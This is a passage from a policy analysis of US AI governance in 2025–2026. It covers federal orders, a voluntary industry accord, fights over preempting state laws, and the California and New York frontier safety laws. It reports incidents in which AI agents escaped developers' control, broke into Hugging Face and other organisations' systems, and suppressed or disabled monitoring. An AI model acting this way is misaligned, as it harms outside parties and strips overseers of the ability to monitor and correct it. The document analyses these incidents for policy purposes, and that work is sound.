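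Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Sanders was close to right about the law, but Thierer had a point about the pressure on companies to take part. The law firm Taft warned developers in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that taking part might become an industry norm. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, pointed out that a participating developer would struggle to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order does not define a standard.

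The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, but the White House declined to publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed it was final but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and coverage thresholds are classified. Although the framework itself is not, the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. There may be good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it could help attackers or let developers train their models to the test. It's harder to see why the public can't know how long the government keeps a model or whether anyone has to act on the results.

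### The accord and the task force

After several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign the accord.

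According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- The first is monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
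- An outside auditor or evaluator does its own check.
- Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is much broader than the June order. It covers alignment, biosecurity and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies while a company is still training a model. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks was already congratulating the companies on accepting responsibility. The text does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

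Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

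The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "inadequate corrective action". The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on hacking, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

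An incident reporting system would go beyond Biden's order, which required reports on training plans, security and test results, but not on incidents. No rule backs the warning to companies, so it works only as far as they fear the administration's displeasure. Ferguson's commission can already sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that advertised audits it never carried out might be in some legal trouble. That would enforce the accord only indirectly, and it would not help with a company that openly dropped out.

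### The measures side by side

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Who can enforce it? | What can the public see? | Accidents or abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's reporting duty (October 2023 to January 2025) | Yes | Commerce Department | The criteria, but not the reports | Accidents; separate principles on abuse |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | No, only agencies | The president | Full text | Neither; it removes earlier measures |
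| CAISI's mission and testing agreements (2025 and 2026) | No, joining is voluntary | Nobody can make a developer join | Announcements and some test results | Accidents, mainly misuse |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No | The White House, over agencies | Full text | Accidents, in its safety parts |
| "Woke AI" order (July 2025) | Yes, if they sell to the government | Agencies, through purchasing | Full text | Not accidents; it may add to officials' power |
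| Order on testing (June 2026) | No, only agencies | Nobody, over developers | The text, but not the benchmarks | Accidents, hacking only |
| Testing framework (August 2026) | No | Nobody | Almost nothing | Presumably the same as the June order |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Only "morally" | The companies' own boards | The text; the audit reports go to boards | Accidents, including misalignment |
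| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | No | Nobody; it relies on political pressure | Its members and its announcements | Accidents |

### Is this still deregulation?

As a description of the law, "deregulation" is accurate. In January 2025 a company training a frontier model owed the federal government reports on it. By December 2026 none of the surviving measures required such a company to test its model, report on it or delay a release. (The administration's moves against state AI laws push in the same direction.)

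The word "deregulatory" no longer describes what officials do day to day. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, up from two. The NSA has a role in assessing new models, and a task force led by the director of national intelligence is seeking reports of accidents. The law firm King & Spalding called the June order the administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance, although the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overlooks the agreements that CAISI had signed in May.

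A critic would be mostly right to say that Trump replaced a binding but thin regime with a voluntary and partly secret one. Under Biden, companies' reports also went only to officials, but the criteria were public. Anyone could read and dispute the threshold, and Commerce invited comments on its proposed rule. Now only people with a security clearance can dispute the threshold.

The administration's best reply is that its approach is better informed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences, and for that purpose a month with the model itself is more useful than a company's summary of its own tests. Measuring capability also makes more sense than counting training operations. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Biden's default threshold would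 not have covered GPT-5, although the Commerce Department had the power to change the threshold.

These are good arguments for testing models, but not against requiring reports. The Biden administration had both the reporting duty and voluntary access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Trump could have kept the reporting duty while expanding voluntary access.

The claim to speed is also partly right. Commerce took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose a rule, while Trump's agencies produced their framework in two months. But by then the Trump administration had gone more than 18 months with neither a reporting duty nor a framework to replace it, and for most of that time CAISI's agreements covered only two companies.

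Voluntary testing works as long as developers want to take part, and so far the largest ones mostly have. It is weakest when a company is in a hurry or has had a bad result, which is when the government most needs to look. The task force's complaint about late notification suggests that voluntary reporting was already slow by October. Mandatory incident reporting would address much of this criticism, and the task force could still recommend it before its time runs out in February.

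All this supports the weaker version of the premise about caution in the argument about an American lead. The federal government allows companies to be careful and has lately encouraged them to be, but it does not require it. Supporters of the argument therefore have to rely on other sources for the rest of the caution, such as state law or the companies themselves.

None of the measures added since January 2025 is designed to limit abuse of power, and the June order may increase the opportunity for it, because the NSA could get the most capable hacking models before almost anyone else. The order attaches conditions to the government's access, on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but they mainly protect the developer. It sets no limits to protect the people whose phones and computers such a model could break into.

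## How far has Washington gone towards overriding state AI laws?

State laws could require some of the caution that federal law no longer does, if Washington doesn't override them. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai published by S&P Global. Most state AI laws cover everyday uses in areas such as hiring, health care and consumer protection, but California, New York and Illinois also have laws on the safety of frontier models. The administration has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. By the end of November 2026, it had no statute overriding them and no court ruling on its preemption theories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

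### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can write a statute that explicitly replaces state law, which lawyers call express preemption. A court can also find implied preemption, usually because a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal law. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains that both kinds require a statute, or a regulation that an agency issued under powers Congress gave it. An executive order is neither, and it binds only federal agencies.

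Even a federal statute doesn't immediately end state laws if anyone disputes its reach, because somebody has to raise preemption in court. A company can do so as a defence when a state tries to fine it, or sue state officials beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. One state can sue another, and the federal government can sue a state directly. Until a court rules, companies have to obey the state law. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) also advised them to do so.

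The administration's own deregulation makes its legal case against state AI laws harder. To argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, the government has to point to a specific federal law. A Commerce Department regulation on reporting might have met that need, but Trump revoked Biden's order before Commerce had finished writing the regulation.

### The moratorium

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision restricting state AI regulation from Trump's bill of tax and spending cuts. Republicans had first proposed a ten-year ban, then changed it so that only states that refrained from regulating AI would get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save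 the provision with a five-year version that spared laws protecting children and musicians. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, backed out of that deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision.

The ban had more support than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it only after the compromise collapsed, and one campaigner against the ban said that hours earlier it had looked likely to survive. Still, most Republican governors had opposed it. Some opponents were also open to federal rules. In a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that the result left room to write a national framework.

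Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, using the annual defence bill, after Trump demanded "one Federal Standard". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, admitted that the idea was controversial, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*. Congress left it out of the bill.

### The December 2025 order

Trump then turned to his own agencies. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order he signed on December 11, he gave them several jobs:

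- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally.
- Commerce was also to deny states on the list their share of the money left over from a $42.45 billion broadband programme. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
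- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the task force can still challenge such laws in court.

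The first court case came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over a law against "algorithmic discrimination". The Justice Department moved to join the suit, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional discrimination while letting them discriminate to increase diversity. That argument doesn't depend on any federal AI policy, so it didn't test the order's theories about preemption.

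On May 14, before a judge could rule on xAI's lawsuit, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notifying consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators had been trying to amend the law and delay its start before xAI sued, so federal pressure was at most part of the reason. Still, the episode suggests that Washington can get state laws weakened without winning in court.

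In August, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Neither case concerned frontier models. But the order's objection to forced disclosure could still apply to the frontier safety laws, because they rely heavily on requiring developers to publish information.

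Washington has been slow to spell out its threat to withhold funding from states over their AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported in March that Commerce had postponed its guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. In a June letter released by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), members of Congress complained that states still lacked basic guidance. It isn't clear that Commerce has the power to tie this money to state AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* points out that Cruz had wanted Congress to legislate such a condition, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce could already impose one. The threat may still deter states fairly well, since a state that doesn't know how much funding a new law would cost it has a reason to wait.

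The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. States have good grounds to object. They have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside the FTC's, and Ropes & Gray expects them to argue that the commission would be claiming a major new power without clear permission from Congress. The FCC has an even weaker case for preemption, because its authority covers communications services. The argument that state laws burden interstate commerce must also overcome a recent Supreme Court decision that a law's effects outside the state are not enough to invalidate it.

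### The bills of 2026

A statute would avoid most of these problems. In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

Under the draft, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. They would also have to explain how they protect model weights, what they do about models that might evade oversight inside the company, and how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic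 risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest developers would face an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Biden's order required much less than this. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law, so a later president could not have ended them alone. Even so, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but didn't think this justified taking power away from the states.

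On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national rules for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). States could not add "new substantive obligations" for developers in those areas, but they would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for people and companies that use AI.

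Trahan went further on November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next House in the midterms. She published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal law did. Broadband Breakfast reports that the lawmakers behind the bill are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. They will have to reintroduce it in January, because unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends. They also have to settle who decides whether a state law is "more protective". That judgment is easy when a state sets a shorter reporting deadline, but much harder when it requires a different kind of audit.

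Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate Senate bill that would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and by mid-September they had not published the bill's text.

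Other bills would add federal powers. One from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require tests before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. On September 29, the day Trump signed his voluntary accord with the companies, a single objection stopped a bill that would have made federal review of models mandatory. A single objection can stop a bill only when its supporters are trying to skip the usual debate and vote, so the failure is little evidence of how many members supported it.

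In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require the evaluators who tested models to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Senate draft would instead make a company go to court to get its model released. The difference matters most for misalignment, where the evidence before release may be worrying but not prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic's bill is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in June for a government that could block models that failed their tests.

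| Proposal | What it would require | What would happen to state laws | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | Safety frameworks and twice-yearly audits for large developers | Three-year bar on laws about model development | Never introduced in that form; a narrower bill followed |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Transparency, audits and incident reports, scaled to size | No new duties for developers in those areas | Before the House, but its authors are rewriting it |
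| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; government may block a release | Overrides state AI laws | In negotiation, with no text by mid-September |
| Mandatory-review bill (September) | Federal review of models | No known effect | Stopped by one objection on September 29 |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Outside evaluation; government needs a court to block a release | Overrides some state laws | Anthropic is revising it |
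| Trahan's outline (November) | Federal minimum standards | Stronger state laws survive | Planned for the new House in January |

### Should there be one national standard?

Supporters of a single standard complain most often about conflicting duties. Altman told Cruz in 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of rules, and Trump's order adds that start-ups suffer most. This argument has some force when applied to all 145 of the previous year's laws. It is much weaker for frontier safety, where few states have acted and the companies concerned are among the richest start-ups in history. Laws that differ also don't always conflict. A company can often satisfy several disclosure laws by meeting the strictest, although it still has to pay for the extra paperwork.

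National security is a better argument, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers every state, and some of the evidence about such models is classified. New York, for example, can't see the NSA's hacking benchmarks. Two members of Congress also objected, in a letter that S&P Global describes, that New York's frontier law makes the state a "de facto national regulator", although most Americans have no vote there. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to establish a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). But wanting federal rules doesn't commit them to giving up their own, and none of these is an argument for having no rules at all.

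The main objection is that Washington may remove the state rules and never replace them. Blackburn made roughly this point in 2025, when she said that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted. State laws also give companies a reason to accept a federal law, and that reason would largely disappear if Congress banned the state laws first.

Opponents also worry that a federal rule would prevent states from setting stricter ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the June draft would stop states from dealing with new harms. The following month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the draft had already been law, a state that wanted developers to isolate such agents better would probably have had to persuade Congress or wait up to three years. Anthropic expects transformative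 AI by 2028, within that period.

### Replacing state rules or leaving a gap

How overriding state AI laws affects the claim that an American lead is safer depends on whether binding federal rules replace them. The 2025 moratorium would not have provided a replacement. The December order would mostly have the same effect if its legal theories succeeded, because it calls for an agency to consider only one replacement, an FCC disclosure standard. The administration's tests and pledges are voluntary, so they can't take the place of binding rules. The June draft would have replaced the state frontier laws with federal duties, but it would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

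Blocking state AI laws without replacing them, as the moratorium would, weakens the argument that an American lead reduces the risk of accidents. It would stop the authorities most able to require care from developers while the federal government requires none, so using a longer lead for safety would depend on the companies' own restraint. Replacing state laws with federal rules could strengthen the argument. The Senate draft would give the government its first legal way to use a lead for safety, by letting it hold back an unsafe model. Someone who believes the lead-time argument should therefore welcome that kind of preemption and be alarmed by the moratorium.

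The White House has mostly pushed to override state AI laws without federal rules to replace them, while this year's main bills in Congress lean towards replacing them with federal rules. A preemption statute would be harder to undo than anything Trump has signed, but none of these bills has passed, so the campaign has so far done little direct damage to frontier safety. It is mainly evidence of what the administration would do if it could, and Congress's repeated refusals suggest that it may not be able to.

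Abuse of power is a separate issue, because the main duties in these bills fall on developers rather than on officials who use AI. Moving authority to Washington could make abuse easier, since officials could threaten to block a model whose developer had refused them a favour. The Senate negotiators included a right to challenge decisions in federal court, which would offer some protection. The June draft would also offer some by letting state attorneys general, who don't answer to the president, enforce the federal standards.

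## What do the California and New York frontier safety laws require, and can they replace federal rules?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Federal law requires none of this. But neither act lets a state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes. She signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect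 on January 1, 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and that long passages of the two texts are now identical.

### Who has to comply

Both laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

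The computing threshold is the same as in Biden's order and may likewise miss very capable models such as GPT-5. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but it can't change them itself. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* questions whether the department can persuade the legislature.

### Promises a company can be fined for breaking

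The central duty is to publish a safety framework, legally called a "frontier AI framework". According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights, uses outside evaluators and handles risks from models it runs internally.

These requirements all concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The June draft in Congress uses the same figures. The model has to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control, so both laws clearly cover misalignment.

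When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Neither act sets a safety standard. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The laws have some force because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it. Companies had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made them enforceable.

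Companies have a reason to promise less, because a developer that says it will never release a model with a certain capability risks a fine if it does, while one that says it will "consider" a delay risks very little. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks at any time, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. This lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards, which they often couldn't under a purely voluntary system. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

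### Which incidents count

Both laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

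California requires developers to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they conclude that an incident has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

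These definitions leave a large gap for anyone who cares about the American lead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of a frontier model, the theft would probably not be reportable on that ground alone until it led to death or injury. The legislature could have used a wider definition, as it did in SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers, which includes theft that causes only property damage.

That chapter protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting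 channel. But an engineer outside the safety team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

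| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Which models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
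| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff; requires an anonymous channel | Nothing |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
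| Agency's power to add duties | Almost none | May add reporting and publication duties |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

### No licence and no outside test

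Neither law requires a developer to get a licence, outside testing or approval before releasing a model. A company whose own assessment finds a catastrophic risk can still release the model, unless its framework prohibits it.

New York's law comes closest to licensing. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only has to give details such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which adds up to $365,000 over a year.

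An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

Both laws partly cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer must publish a report only once it makes a model available to others, so it could use a very capable model internally for a year without publishing anything specific to that model. Its framework must still cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of that risk and report any critical safety incident. Both states exempt these summaries and incident reports from their public records laws, so the public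 does not see them. This matters more as companies keep their strongest models for themselves, because accidents can happen before there is any release to review.

### Compliance so far

It's hard to tell how well SB 53 is working because California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its yearly anonymized summary of incidents until 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028.

The most specific public complaint came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, SB 53 allows the attorney general to punish OpenAI for breaking that commitment. The complaint also shows a benefit of the law, since a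 group with no access to OpenAI's systems could compare what the company had promised with what it had published.

OpenAI had meanwhile changed its position on the law because of the attack on Hugging Face. It had originally opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted legislators to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

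### The Hugging Face attack under each law

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, in an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

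SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. But California officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho's (2026) article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The text mostly supports them. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only plausible ground for a report is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception probably wouldn't apply. A lawyer could also argue that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together show a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and getting around OpenAI's controls doesn't necessarily mean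 deceiving OpenAI.

If the attack did qualify, and the models had passed the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the attack to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Its announcement alone would not have met that requirement. Counting from the announcement, the latest possible deadline would have been August 5, and the maximum fine for missing it would have been $1 million.

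New York's law was not yet in force, so OpenAI had no obligations under it. If it had been, the same definition would have raised the same doubts, but the deadline would have been July 24 at the latest. A first violation could have cost $1 million and a later one $3 million. New York would also have had to show that the models were developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could be difficult for an experimental model that no customer has used.

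A later incident fits the law better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An agent that hides its behaviour from its developer's monitors is close to what the deception clause describes, though the state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

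The law's supporters had expected it to cover more. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. The Hugging Face attack was arguably both. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which Anthropic and Meta models got into other organisations' systems, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed the law "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

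A law that covers only deaths, enormous losses and a narrow kind of deception will miss most warnings that come before a disaster. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare and too destructive to learn from alone. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold, but it has no equivalent provision for near misses with frontier models.

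### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack anyway. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Both laws apply to any business.

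Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its monitoring. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

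OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta partly support his reply. His reply is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI told the public its testing was under control when it wasn't. That claim will depend on the company's own statements and records.

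Under the general laws, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53 punishes a developer's violations with fines. Fines under the general laws are lower than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. They would total $400,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but could be far higher if the judge counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

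General laws may also be harder for the federal government to remove. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave them in place. Florida, like California, is using them, and had already sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices and harm to children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* called it the first state-led lawsuit against the company.

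Lawsuits have drawbacks as a way to make AI safer. They usually come after the damage, and an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors. Lawsuits can also be slow to produce information. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and his complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public material and redacted messages. If SB 53 had required reports of all 80 incidents, the state would have had at least a short account of each one months earlier.

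### Can a few states set a national floor?

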